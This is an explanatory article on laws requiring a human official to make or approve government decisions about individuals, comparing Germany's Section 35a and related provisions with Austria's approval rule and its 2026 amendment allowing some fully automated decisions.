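# Laws requiring a human official to make or sign administrative decisions

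## What these laws require and five questions to ask of them

Many countries have human-decision rules, which are laws that require a human official to make, approve or review government decisions about individual people. These rules may appear in a constitution, a general act on administrative procedure, a data-protection regulation or the statute that sets up a single benefit. For example, a tax office might need an official to sign every penalty, or might have to give taxpayers an official to turn to after a computer issues a penalty.

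Legislatures had little reason to write these rules while only people could do the work. German authorities first automated routine mass procedures in finance, welfare and personnel in the 1960s, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer recount in *Germany* (2026). Since 2017, German federal law has allowed some decisions with no human involvement. Austria requires an official's approval. European Union law gives people a right against certain decisions based on automated processing alone. Australia has had to revisit the question of human involvement since Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts against hundreds of thousands of people. The United States relies mostly on constitutional guarantees of fair procedure and scattered statutes.

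The rules serve two purposes. One is fairness to the individual: an official can consider a fact for which the program has no field, listen to an explanation and answer for the result. The other is to check the government's own conduct. If a government gives an unlawful order, an official whose signature the law requires could refuse to sign. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* describes the kind of order an official might refuse. In Henan, China, in 2022, local authorities used a Covid-tracking system to give a high-risk code to hundreds of people who were planning to protest over a financial scandal, and the code stopped them from travelling.

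### From the facts to the stopped payment

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public authority that changes one person's legal position, such as a fine, a benefit cut or a permit. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) similarly defines it as an individual measure that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests. German law adds that the measure must have a direct legal effect outside the authority, according to the English wording in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's guide, *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)*. So a risk score shown to a caseworker is usually not a decision, even if it almost entirely determines the decision that follows.

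Suppose an agency is reviewing a man's housing benefit. It starts with the facts, and a payroll record suggests that his income has risen. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative-law principles, says he should get a chance to respond before the agency rules against him. The record may, for example, belong to someone else with the same name.

The next step is the decision, in which a person or program applies the rule to the facts. For example, if a claimant's income exceeds the limit, the benefit ends. An official approves the result by adopting it as the authority's own, often with a signature. A clerk working on paper may decide and approve at the same time, but when a program produces the result, approval becomes a separate click or is omitted.

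Then the agency notifies the person of the decision, the reasons for it and how to appeal. In most legal systems, according to the handbook, a decision has no legal effect on a person until the authority notifies them. A notice can contain so little information that it is unclear whether a decision exists. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reports that an authority in Amsterdam refused Covid support through a digital form and then, when the applicant objected, declined to treat the refusal as a formal decision. The District Court of Amsterdam held that it was one, which made an appeal possible.

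Execution is the last stage, and the number of people it requires varies a good deal. To stop a payment, the agency's system only has to omit the next transfer. Seizing part of a wage to recover an overpayment usually takes an order to an employer, whose payroll staff must act on it. An arrest requires officers. A required approval gives a person a chance to step in, and that chance matters most when execution needs no people. The handbook treats execution as carrying out a decision already made, though it grants that this may require further decisions. It also accepts execution by algorithm, provided the authority informs the people affected. A statute that requires a human for "decisions" may therefore leave everything after the decision to software.

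### How much the law leaves open, and how much the computer does

Human-decision rules often depend on how much choice the law gives the authority. In a bound decision, the authority has no choice, because only one outcome is lawful once the facts are known. For example, the office must register a car if the driver's papers are in order. The facts can still be hard to establish. The authority may need a home visit to find out whether two flatmates live together as a couple, even if the benefit rate follows automatically from the answer.

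Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. A town that receives a café's application for pavement tables might lawfully approve it, refuse it, or approve it only until ten at night. The freedom includes whether to act at all, as ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, states in its glossary entry *Discretionary power (Administrative)*. For example, an officer who may tow a badly parked car may also leave it where it is.

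A margin of appreciation concerns the condition and not the consequence. It is freedom in judging whether a legal condition is met, and courts review that judgement only in part. An examiner who marks a state examination has such a margin. If the essay fails, the candidate fails, and the examiner has no choice about that; but a court will check that the marking was fair and followed the rules without marking the essay again. (The European Court of Human Rights uses the same phrase for something else, the leeway it allows to states.)

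An authority issues a fully automated decision with no human involvement in the individual case. In partial automation, a computer does some of the work and a person does the rest. Few countries define full automation in statute. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, identifies Spain as the clearest exception. A 2015 Spanish law covers acts that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a civil servant.

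Two hypothetical cases that Conticelli put to lawyers in several countries show the difference. In the first, a restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a government platform, and a page tells her that she does not qualify. No official has looked at her application. In the second, a woman applies for a licence to sell newspapers from a kiosk, and the local authority refuses because an AI program has given a negative opinion. An official issued this refusal, so the automation is only partial, but the official may have added only a signature to the program's opinion. Much of the difficulty with human-decision rules arises in cases like the second.

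The amount of choice and the amount of automation vary independently. In Ferrari Zumbini's examples, a speeding fine from a camera is bound and fully automated, while a benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score is discretionary and partly automated. Officials still make many bound decisions by hand because their office lacks the software or training.

Discretion can also move from individual decisions to the design of a system. If a hospital authority programs a system to rank patients on a waiting list, someone has to decide in advance how to weigh age against severity. That person exercises discretion once, for all patients, before seeing any patient's file. The definition of full automation refers to the individual case because people are involved somewhere in every automated system.

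### Four forms of the rule

A legislature can reserve some decisions for people. In 2021, the Spanish region of Aragon prohibited automated administrative acts wherever the authority must apply subjective criteria. Germany's Section 35a similarly allows full automation only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Decisions outside the reserved class can be made without an official.

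Another approach is to require approval of each decision. Austria's general procedure act requires an authorised person to approve written decisions by signature, or by an electronic equivalent that proves who approved them (Zußner, *Austria*, 2026). A rule like this specifies an act and who must perform it, but it need not require any amount of thought. Its wording may also allow batch approval, in which a single act covers many decisions.

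A more demanding rule requires meaningful human involvement, which means that someone has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. The Council of Europe handbook calls for this where authorities impose sanctions, either before or after the decision. It also warns against bias in both directions, since an official who always confirms or always cancels algorithmic penalties is not a useful reviewer. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 confines AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves a person solely responsible for the measure. Ferrari Zumbini reads this to mean that an official must be able to examine each output before it becomes final, and be free to override it. That seems the natural reading, although making an official responsible does not by itself give them time to examine the outputs.

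Finally, the law can offer review on request, so that a human looks at an automated decision only if the person affected asks. For decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or interests, the handbook recommends letting the person ask for a human either to make the decision or to review the result. It adds that authorities must tell people that an algorithm was involved, since few would otherwise think to ask.

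### An invented example: 10,000 terminations a month

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agency ends 10,000 benefits a month and 3% of recipients ask for review. Of the terminations, 2,000 involve discretion, such as whether to excuse a missed appointment, and the other 8,000 follow from an income limit. Examining a file properly takes 15 minutes, and one official has 150 hours a month for files.

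| Form of rule | Cases a person sees each month | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with discretion reserved for people | 2,000 | 500 hours |
| Approval of each decision | Anywhere from 0 to 10,000 | From minutes to 2,500 hours |
| Meaningful human involvement in every case | 10,000 | 2,500 hours, or about 17 officials |
| Review on request | 300 | 75 hours |

The approval row has such a wide range because an official can sign a case without examining it. If the law allows batch approval, one official can sign a list of 10,000 names without opening a file. If it requires a signature on each decision, the same official could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in about 83 hours, well within the month, and the agency's records would show 10,000 individual human approvals.

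Review on request takes little work because 9,700 files stay closed, but the number of errors it catches depends on who asks. If 500 of the terminations are wrong and the people affected are no more likely to ask than anyone else, reviewers will see 15 of the 500. Even if all 300 requests came from people wrongly cut off, 200 errors would stand. Under the handbook's default rule, an appeal suspends a decision unless the law provides otherwise. If a request for review does not, the recipient goes without the money while waiting.

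Batch approval and review on request each serve one of the two purposes better than the other. Batch approval does little for fairness because no recipient gets individual attention, but it lets one person stop all 10,000 terminations by declining to sign. Review on request can be quite fair to those who use it, but the agency can carry out the whole month's terminations before any official has a chance to refuse.

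### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any human-decision rule, whatever its form.

1. Which decisions does it cover? A rule for "decisions" may miss a score that comes before the decision or a seizure that follows it. A rule for fully automated decisions misses the kiosk licence.

2. What must the person do? To sign, to approve, to consider the file and to bear responsibility are four different duties, and only considering the file clearly involves reading it.

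3. Who can waive the rule? A waiver is a lawful act that lifts the requirement, and depending on the rule it may lie with the legislature, with the agency or with the person affected. Austria's legislature has used its power for tax: the federal fiscal act treats automated tax decisions as approved, and nobody need sign them. A safeguard that exists only as an executive directive is easier still to remove. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI without needing a vote in Congress.

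4. What happens on a breach? In Austria a decision without the required approval counts as never issued, so it binds nobody. German scholars mostly take the view that an automated decision without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but not void, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report. The practical gap is large, because an unlawful decision generally stands until someone challenges it, and the time for a challenge can run out.

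5. Who can enforce it? Usually the person affected can go to court. That person must first learn that no official took part, which a letter with a printed name at the bottom may not reveal. If nobody else has the right to sue, a breach that runs through all 10,000 files depends on one recipient who finds out, can afford to litigate, and wins a ruling broad enough to help the other 9,999.

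## Deciding which cases may go without an official: Germany's Section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act reserves some decisions for people indirectly, by setting the conditions under which an authority may decide without them. Its single sentence, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* prints in German, allows an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

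Section 35a began as an addition to a tax bill. In December 2015 the federal government proposed to let tax offices assess taxes by computer alone. In May 2016 the finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, recommended matching provisions for general administration and social benefits, as Ludwigs and Velling (2023) recount in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*. Germany has separate procedural codes for the three fields because the finance and social ministries had insisted on keeping their own. The legislature tries to keep the codes consistent. All three provisions took effect on 1 January 2017 and were meant to make procedures faster and cheaper.

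They also ended an argument that had run since the 1950s. Critics held that a machine could not issue an administrative decision because an official measure needs a human act of will. Others replied that officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to the machine, and that every result traces back to that choice. Section 35a adopts the second view for bound decisions. The committee stayed closer to the critics on discretion, reasoning that both exercising discretion and assessing an individual situation require a human act of will.

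### First test: a legal provision must permit it

The permission can be in an act of parliament, a regulation or a bylaw. An agency cannot grant itself permission through internal guidelines. Under the constitution, parliament itself must decide matters essential to the exercise of fundamental rights, while a regulation may be enough for lesser matters. The provision granting permission need not mention Section 35a.

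Lawmakers have a practical reason to make this choice themselves. Once software applies a rule, programmers have to work every amendment into the code. In a complex program that can take a long time, so a legislature that permits automation accepts that its next reform may reach people late. But the scholar Stegmüller, whom Ludwigs and Velling quote, calls the requirement for lawmakers' permission formalistic and hostile to electronic government.

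Lawmakers have used the power sparingly. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name the broadcasting-fee notice and motor vehicle registration as the main working examples and also cite provisions in the statutes on electrical equipment, batteries and federal travel expenses.

Some automated decisions long predate Section 35a. Under German law, a red traffic light is an order to everyone who faces it, and no official switches it on. Read literally, Section 35a would require a legal provision permitting this. Some scholars read the section narrowly, as not covering long-established uses that pose none of the dangers it was meant to prevent. Others find the permission in the traffic code's rules on signals. For multiple-choice examinations, which computers have also marked for years, they would first ask whether the mark is the final decision or only prepares it.

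Because Germany is a federation, Section 35a does not apply in the same way everywhere. Seven of the sixteen states have copied it into their own procedure acts, six apply the federal text by reference, and Bavaria has taken a different approach. Bremen and Thuringia had no such rule in 2023, though Bremen's 1947 constitution contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines". Ludwigs and Velling conclude that full automation is probably unlawful in these two states until a provision permits it, since Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, requires a legal basis anyway.

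### Second test: no discretion and no margin of appreciation

Most cases are easy to sort. Section 35a excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation, but not bound decisions. Planning decisions are clearly excluded because they weigh competing interests. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, so are decisions in which third parties must take part or another authority must give an opinion. Cases that fall between these and bound decisions are harder to sort.

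Some statutes use vague terms whose application courts fully review. Suppose a statute requires an authority to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. The authority has no discretion, because it must refuse once the condition is met. It also has no margin of appreciation if a court will decide for itself what the public interest demands. The wording of Section 35a therefore does not exclude the case from full automation, although few people would want a fixed program to decide it.

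Several scholars would therefore widen the exclusion to cover any term that is hard to interpret. They argue that a term's complexity makes automation risky, however closely a court reviews the result. Ludwigs and Velling answer that neither the wording nor the drafting history supports this reading. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regretfully agree about the history. The wider reading makes better policy, but the legislature based the exclusion on whether the authority or the court has the last word, not on how hard the question is.

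The 2016 law also added a safeguard to Section 24 of the procedure act. An authority that uses automatic equipment must consider any relevant facts the person raises that the automatic procedure would miss. The system must then send the file to an official. Ludwigs and Velling expect most complex cases to be taken out of full automation at this point. The safeguard is weaker where the facts are agreed and only the meaning of a term is in dispute. It also depends on the person having had a chance to speak, and Section 28 of the same act lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automatic equipment.

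An office can use an internal guideline to fix in advance how it will exercise its discretion. In the earlier example of a town that may approve or refuse a café's pavement tables, the licensing office might adopt a guideline that every café with three metres of free pavement gets its tables until ten at night. The statute still grants discretion, but the office is now bound by its guideline and must treat like cases alike. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. Ludwigs and Velling would allow automation if the guideline leaves only one lawful outcome.

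The town would still need a legal provision that permits automation, since the guideline only addresses discretion. But the office that wants to automate can write the guideline itself, without a vote. In doing so, it gives up its freedom to decide otherwise in ordinary cases.

A statute that prescribes only the normal outcome does not have this effect. If the law requires officials to refuse as a rule but allows exceptions, someone has to check each file for unusual circumstances, which is an individual assessment.

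**Discretion reduced to a single lawful outcome.** Sometimes a statute grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful decision. An authority may normally decide whether to act against a defective shop sign, for example, but if a heavy sign hangs loose over a school entrance, the only lawful course is to order its removal. German lawyers call this discretion reduced to zero. Most of the commentators whom Ludwigs and Velling survey treat such a decision as bound in substance and would let Section 35a apply. At least one, Windoffer, keeps to the wording of the statute, which grants discretion, and so would rule out automation.

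The majority view works where the reduction has a general cause, such as a guideline. But where the cause lies in the particular facts, as with the sign, Ludwigs and Velling thought in 2023 that no algorithm could yet establish it. Better software may change that, but it would not remove the legal doubts that some scholars also have. Someone has to find that a case is one of the rare ones with only one lawful answer, and that finding is the kind of individual assessment the committee wanted to leave to people.

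### A broadcasting-fee notice and a police order

A fee on households and businesses helps to finance Germany's public broadcasters. Notices for this fee meet the first test because Section 10a of the interstate treaty on the fee has permitted fully automated notices since 1 June 2020. They also meet the second, because the treaty fixes who owes the fee and how much, leaving the broadcaster no choice. Section 10a follows the model of Section 35a on this point, so it would not cover a ruling that did involve a choice.

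By contrast, an order to a man to leave a station forecourt fails the second test, because police officers usually have discretion over whether to step in and how. It would very likely fail the first test too, because it restricts personal freedom and the permission would therefore have to come from parliament itself. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer contrast police law with tax because police measures seriously restrict individual rights and fairness requires looking at each situation. If the danger were so acute that only one response was lawful, the police would know this from what was happening on the forecourt, not from a general rule.

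The order therefore needs an officer, but Section 35a does not restrict software that may lead the officer to that man, because the software does not issue the order. Hesse has passed a law that lets its police mine data with software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia have followed with their own rules on automated data comparison.

### Why partly automated decisions fall outside the rule

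The procedure act has provided for decisions made with the help of automatic equipment since 1976. Section 35a, added by the 2016 law, sets conditions only for decisions made "entirely" by such equipment, with no human involvement. No statute defines the boundary between partial and full automation. Scholars usually describe automation as partial when a caseworker establishes the facts and a machine applies the rule to them, and as full when software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts.

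A decision remains fully automated if a clerk only corrects an address or posts the letter, because its content is the same. It is no longer fully automated if the system sends the file to an official whose changes affect the result. In practice, systems may send every refusal of a favourable decision to an official and issue only the grants automatically.

The reason for the exemption is that a person who can exercise judgement is still there. How much they exercise it is another question. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that German law puts up few barriers to decision-support systems, and warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. An official who has discretion and never uses it makes a legal error, but the file may show nothing except a signature. (Under the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit score as a decision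 in its own right where a bank relies on it heavily.)

In July 2026, for example, the federal cabinet backed the use of AI in processing asylum applications while leaving the final decision to a person, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). An asylum ruling is clearly not a routine bound decision like a fee notice, but the two tests do not apply because an official makes the final decision. An agency that wants to automate a difficult field can therefore satisfy Section 35a by adding an official, and the section does not require that official to read the file.

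### Looser rules for tax, social benefits and Bavaria

Under Section 155(4) of the Tax Code, tax offices need no further provision to assess a tax by computer alone, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A reason can arise in three ways. The tax administration's risk-management system may flag the return, using criteria that the authorities keep secret. A random check may select it. Or the taxpayer may ask for an official by using a designated part of the return to describe what they think a person should look at.

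The taxpayer's request is the only one of the three that the person affected controls. It takes a few lines of text and works before the decision, which makes it more useful than most forms of review on request. A taxpayer who claims an odd expense can explain it before the assessment arrives. But the taxpayer has to know in advance which entry a program might mishandle, and a wrong figure supplied by a third party may look ordinary to everyone until the tax bill comes.

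Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) applies almost the same test to social benefits and covers a much wider range of decisions. It is typically used to adjust the amount of an ongoing benefit in many identical cases. The authority must consider relevant facts that the person states, as under Section 24, but the code sets no procedure for requesting an official and has no equivalent of the special field on the tax return. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute the difference to the variety of procedures outside tax assessment, which a single fixed form would hardly suit.

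The finance committee did not intend this wording to let computers decide discretionary benefits. In its explanation of Section 31a, it reserves for an official cases that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation, and also cases in which automatic equipment cannot apply the legal condition. The test is therefore stricter than Section 35a on vague terms, at least for now. Whether there is a "reason" to involve an official depends partly on what software can do, so reasons may disappear as programs improve, even if the law stays the same. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider this adaptability an advantage, but it is a weakness for a drafter who wants the guarantee to last.

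Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops both of Section 35a's tests, and neither the text nor the official explanation rules out automating discretionary decisions. Bavarian authorities must instead check the equipment regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and provide suitable controls and legal protection for any use of AI. They must also offer advice, information and hearings in non-digital form, with contact details that are easy to find.

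| Provision | Separate permission needed | Discretion excluded | What brings in an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, general administration | Yes | Yes | Relevant facts the person states |
| Section 155(4), tax assessment | No | Not in so many words | Risk flag, random check or the taxpayer's request |
| Section 31a, social benefits | No | Not in the text, but in the committee's explanation | Relevant facts the person states, or another reason in the case |
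| Article 5(2), Bavaria | No | No | Non-digital advice and hearings on offer |

Under Article 12(3) of the Bavarian act, an authority may enforce a fully automated decision immediately only if a statute authorises immediate enforcement. Section 35a contains no such restriction. A person in Bavaria may therefore face a discretionary decision that no official made, but would normally have some time to contest it before the authority enforces it.

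### Why a later statute can depart from Section 35a

Under its first section, the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply where a more specific federal statute contains a different rule, and Section 35a has no higher rank than the rest of the act. Parliament could pass a housing statute that let a computer decide discretionary applications, and that statute would prevail even if it didn't repeal or mention Section 35a. Ludwigs and Velling conclude that the limit to bound decisions serves "only" as a warning to the legislature. Agencies, however, must follow the limit and cannot lift it themselves.

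Firmer limits have to come from law that ranks above an ordinary statute. The GDPR applies wherever a system processes personal data, and a national statute cannot set it aside. The German constitution may also set limits. Many constitutional lawyers require an unbroken chain of legitimacy from the voters to each exercise of public power, and it is unclear where a machine fits into that chain. Ludwigs and Velling regard the problem as unsolved. A legislature that automated discretionary decisions would therefore take a constitutional risk of uncertain size, which is some deterrent but not a prohibition.

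### What happens on a breach

An automated decision that violates Section 35a is usually unlawful but valid. Courts and scholars hesitate to call it void partly because German law generally treats a decision as void only when its error is both grave and obvious, and full automation is hard to tell apart from partial automation.

A person may be unable to have a decision annulled even if it was automated unlawfully. Ludwigs and Velling class Section 35a as a procedural rule because it does not govern what the decision must contain. Under Section 46 of the procedure act, a person cannot have a decision annulled for a procedural error alone if the error plainly did not affect the result. Suppose a computer issues a correct fee notice, but no legal provision permits the automation. An official would have had to demand the same sum, so the error did not affect the result and the notice stands.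 The requirement of a legal provision is therefore weakest where automation is most common, in bound decisions that the computer got right. A minority of scholars, including Stelkens, would not apply Section 46 here.

Whether an authority can repair the error afterwards is disputed. Section 45 lists procedural defects that later steps can cure, and the lack of a permitting provision is not on the list. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer conclude that no cure is possible, because an official who takes up the case makes a new decision rather than repairing the old one. Ludwigs and Velling would apply Section 45 by analogy.

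In December 2021, the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered a broadcasting-fee notice whose recipient had filed an objection, an internal appeal in which the authority examines its decision again. The court saw no serious reason to doubt that the ruling on the objection had cured any breach of the state's version of Section 35a. On this view, a person who objects that no official examined the case can get the examination the rule was meant to secure, but can then no longer rely on the breach. Authorities have little reason to stop sending notices without an official's involvement, since most recipients never object.

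The consequences are more serious where the law left a choice and a machine made the decision anyway. The decision then has a second defect, because nobody exercised the discretion the law required. Ludwigs and Velling hold that this defect cannot be cured. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think it may make the decision void, meaning that it never binds anyone. Hornung would treat decisions as void only in gross cases, such as when an obviously unsuitable procedure is automated and produces openly discriminatory results. These distinctions do not arise in Austria, where a decision without the required approval does not legally exist.

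The person affected must also notice the breach. Section 37 lets an authority leave the signature and the official's name off a decision issued with automatic equipment. Ludwigs and Velling think the notice must disclose that it was automated, while another commentary calls disclosure merely useful and desirable. Many German notices have long carried a line saying that a data-processing system produced them and that they are valid unsigned. The line is also true of partly automated decisions, so the reader cannot tell from it whether an official was involved.

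Compensation is harder still to obtain. Besides showing that the automation was unlawful, a claimant against the state must show that an official culpably breached a duty owed to them and that this caused a loss. A claim could plausibly arise when a system wrongly fails to divert a file and the resulting delay costs the person money.

### Permits that arise when a deadline expires

German law also allows decisions that neither a person nor a computer makes. Under Section 42a of the procedure act, a permit can count as granted because the authority has let a deadline pass, which lawyers call a deemed approval. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite deemed approvals against the old claim that every administrative decision needs an act of will, since the permit comes from the statute itself.

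A deemed approval favours the applicant, so it cannot be used to cut a benefit or impose a fine. The risk falls on others, such as the neighbours of a workshop that gets its permit because an office was too short of staff to decide in time. They have to live with the noise even though no official considered it.

Deemed approval is currently an exception that applies only where a specific provision orders it. The government wants to reverse this. The federal cabinet adopted a modernisation agenda for its own administration on 1 October 2025 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, 2026). Measure 48 of a separate agenda agreed by the federal government and the states, *Die Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), would make deemed approval the rule and individual exclusion the exception. The federal government's June progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026) adds two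 related measures, under which an application or notification could also count as complete. By then the interior ministry had drafted wording and was consulting the states.

Meanwhile parliament passed a smaller reform that leaves Section 35a unchanged. The law of 3 July 2026, which the Bundesgesetzblatt published as *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), rewrites the deadline rule in Section 42a and changes several other parts of the procedure act. The period is three months unless another provision sets a different one, and it starts when the complete documents arrive. Applicants can demand a certificate that their documents are complete, which should prevent some disputes about when the period started. The authority may extend the period once if the matter is difficult, but must give reasons and do so in time.

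The larger plan then moved quickly, and in early July the coalition parties agreed that applications should count as approved after four months without action, according to *Eil +++ Koalition führt Genehmigungsfiktion ein* (2026). The Lausitzer Rundschau's *Genehmigungsfiktion* (2026) reported that experts warned a hard limit could even lengthen procedures. This is plausible because an office that wants to avoid granting a permit by default has good reason to declare the documents incomplete, or to refuse before the deadline and leave the applicant to appeal.

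The interior ministry's draft of the procedure-law bill appeared in November 2026. Seyfferth's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) reports that the draft would develop the Administrative Procedure Act further and introduce deemed approvals for companies. Approval would now be deemed granted after three months, and the ministry expects savings of €226 million. The same article gave 2 December as the date for cabinet. On that day the government presented a package on reporting duties and simpler building, according to the Lausitzer Rundschau's *Weniger Berichtspflichten und einfacheres Bauen* (2026), but it is not confirmed that the cabinet adopted the procedure bill with it.

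It is also unclear whether the bill will amend Section 35a. The three measures assigned to it in the June report all concern deemed approval or completeness, and none would change the conditions for automated decisions. According to the report, the bill was also expected to include other, unnamed measures from the agenda, so a change remains possible. Parliament would have to pass any amendment, and until then both tests apply as they have since 2017.

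## Deciding what an official must approve: Austria's rule and the 2026 draft to relax it

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act started with a simpler rule than Germany's Section 35a, which divides decisions into those that need an official and those that do not. Under Section 18(3) of the Austrian act, an officeholder of the authority must approve every written decision, and Austrian lawyers understand an officeholder to be a human being. The rule applies even when a machine produces decisions in large numbers. In autumn 2026 parliament passed an amendment that lets authorities issue some decisions without this approval.

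The government explained the amendment in two sets of notes on the parliament's website. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen* of March 2026 accompany the first draft, and its *Erläuterungen* of June accompany the revised bill that went to parliament. The government dropped one of the main safeguards from the revised bill.

### An unapproved decision never takes effect

If a program refuses a restaurant licence and the office posts the letter before an official has approved it, there is legally no refusal and the application is still open. Unlike in Germany, the authority cannot rely on the result being correct.

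The requirement also covers written orders issued during a procedure, such as an instruction to correct a faulty application. The rule is unnecessary for spoken decisions because an official gives them directly. Austria already had exceptions for tax and for the contribution that funds its public broadcaster, ORF.

The recipient of a decision may not learn who approved it. Section 18(4) required every written copy to name the approving official, but the Administrative Court held that printouts of electronically signed documents could omit the name. Most scholars disagreed. The bill adopts the court's view, and the government reasons that the electronic signature already shows which authority is responsible. Knowing the authority is enough for an appeal, but it is less useful to someone who suspects that nobody approved the decision, since a name would at least tell them whom to ask about.

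### What the constitution requires

Section 18(3) is ordinary legislation, and it requires more than the constitution does. In 1980 the Constitutional Court accepted that a computer's output reflects the authority's will if the competent official approves the printed result, or if the authority approves the program in advance and the program leaves its operators nothing to decide. Operators may type in answers to the program's prompts if the rules fully determine what they must enter.

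In 1987 the court upheld provisions on what lawyers then called computer decisions. It held that the constitution prescribes no particular form for an administrative decision. A decision needs no signature or identifiable official, and it need not even result from a choice made in one person's mind.

The court did insist on legal protection, so a decision must make clear which authority people have to proceed against. That authority must actually have initiated the decision and be able to exercise determining influence over the automated process. The requirement would not be met if another body produced decisions and issued them in the authority's name without its involvement.

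The Administrative Court applied these principles to tax in 2006. It held that the office responsible for a tax need not program the computer itself, but that the office, or a contractor acting for it, must enter the relevant data and control the program.

An authority can therefore have determining influence even if no official sees any individual case. It would probably lose that influence if a contractor could change the program without telling the authority.

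### Approving each case or approving the program

Under the 1980 ruling, the legislature can require an official to approve each decision, as Section 18(3) does, or let an official approve the program that will make the decisions. An official who approves each decision catches different errors from one who approves the program.

In the earlier example of a man whose housing benefit is under review, the payroll record might belong to someone else with the same name. An official who looks at his file might notice the mistake, but one who approved the program months earlier could not have, because the program's rule is correct and the false record did not exist yet.

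If the program treats a one-off holiday bonus as monthly income, an official who approves cases one at a time may see a plausible figure in each file and sign every one. Someone who examines the program and tests it on sample cases is much more likely to find the mistake, and can correct it before it affects anyone.

The choice also changes who can refuse. If every case needs approval, many officials must sign to carry out an unlawful instruction, and each of them can decline. If only the program needs approval, the head of the authority can approve it once. An official who later objects to the results can't block them by refusing to sign, unless the authority changes the program and needs a new approval.

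### Section 18a in the March draft

The March draft left Section 18(3) in place and added a new Section 18a, which allowed fully automated decisions in selected matters.

Under the draft, the highest authority in the field, usually a minister, would first issue a regulation naming those matters. Each matter would have to be suitable in view of its facts, legal questions and the state of the technology. The simpler the questions, the more readily it would qualify. The ministry would have to document its reasons. The draft excluded all appeals within the administration. It also left the courts outside Section 18a, because the government wanted people to keep making all judicial decisions.

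Unlike Section 35a, the draft did not automatically exclude matters involving discretion. In Parlament Österreich's March notes, the government argued, as others have in Germany, that an authority can settle in advance how it will use its discretion. It thought this most feasible for decisions with a simple structure. But the draft set no firm limit, so a lot would depend on what a minister considered suitable.

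The person affected could then opt out. Applicants had to do so in their application, and other parties within a week of learning about the procedure. A missed deadline could not be reopened. Opting out guaranteed an official's involvement before there was a decision to contest.

Those who did not opt out could still object afterwards, under a new Section 57b. The objection had to be in writing, arrive in time and identify the decision, but did not have to give reasons. It cancelled the decision retroactively, even if the decision was lawful, and only a human could then issue a new one. The government chose this over an ordinary complaint to a court because a complaint must give reasons why the decision is unlawful, and wanting a human to decide is not such a reason.

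This is a stronger remedy than most forms of review on request, since the authority cannot simply confirm the computer's decision. It helps more when the automated decision ended a benefit, because the objection cancels the termination. If the decision refused a new application, the objection cancels the refusal, but the applicant still receives no benefit while waiting for an official to decide.

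Traffic fines and similar penalties followed separate rules. Authorities could automate two simplified kinds of penalty notice, with no opt-out. A recipient could contest one kind, and the other would lapse if nobody paid within four weeks. If a notice was contested or lapsed, an official would have to open an ordinary investigation.

### What the June bill changed

The revised bill kept the objection but removed the opt-out. It also let authorities name suitable matters themselves where the highest authority had not done so.

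| Feature | March draft | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the suitable matters | The highest authority in the field | The highest authority or, where it has not acted, the deciding authority |
| Opt-out before the decision | Yes | No |
| Objection that brings a human decision | Yes | Yes |
| Time for the authority to cancel or change a decision on its own initiative | Three or six months, in two variants | Two months |

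Without the opt-out, a woman who knows that her circumstances are unusual has to wait for the computer's decision and then object to it, and she must know that she can. The bill helps by requiring the notice to disclose that the decision was fully automated, which is more than the standard line on many German notices discloses, and to include a plain-language summary that covers the right to object.

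The government justifies the wider power to issue regulations mainly on the grounds that independent authorities would otherwise have to wait for a supervising body, but the bill gives other agencies the power too. An agency that wants to save staff time can therefore decide for itself that its cases are suitable for automation, unless a more specific law excludes them. It must publish a list of the automated matters and information about how the system works on its website, and may automate only procedures that begin after publication.

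Parlament Österreich's June notes also set a demanding standard for human involvement. A decision is fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms that content before the authority issues it, even if an official started the process by entering data. Section 18(3) still applies to a computer-generated draft if an official comprehensively examines and then adopts it.

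Read literally, this leaves little room for an official to sign such drafts without reading them. A decision signed that way might count as fully automated, and it would then have no legal effect if no regulation names the matter. But courts do not have to follow the notes, and the recipient would have to show that the official had not read the file.

### Why machine learning needs more than one approval

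In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules and a given input always produces the same output. The government considers it enough for an official, such as the head of the authority, to approve the system's use. Since the program fixes every result in advance, whoever approves it has in a sense approved all the results. This reasoning closely follows the 1980 ruling.

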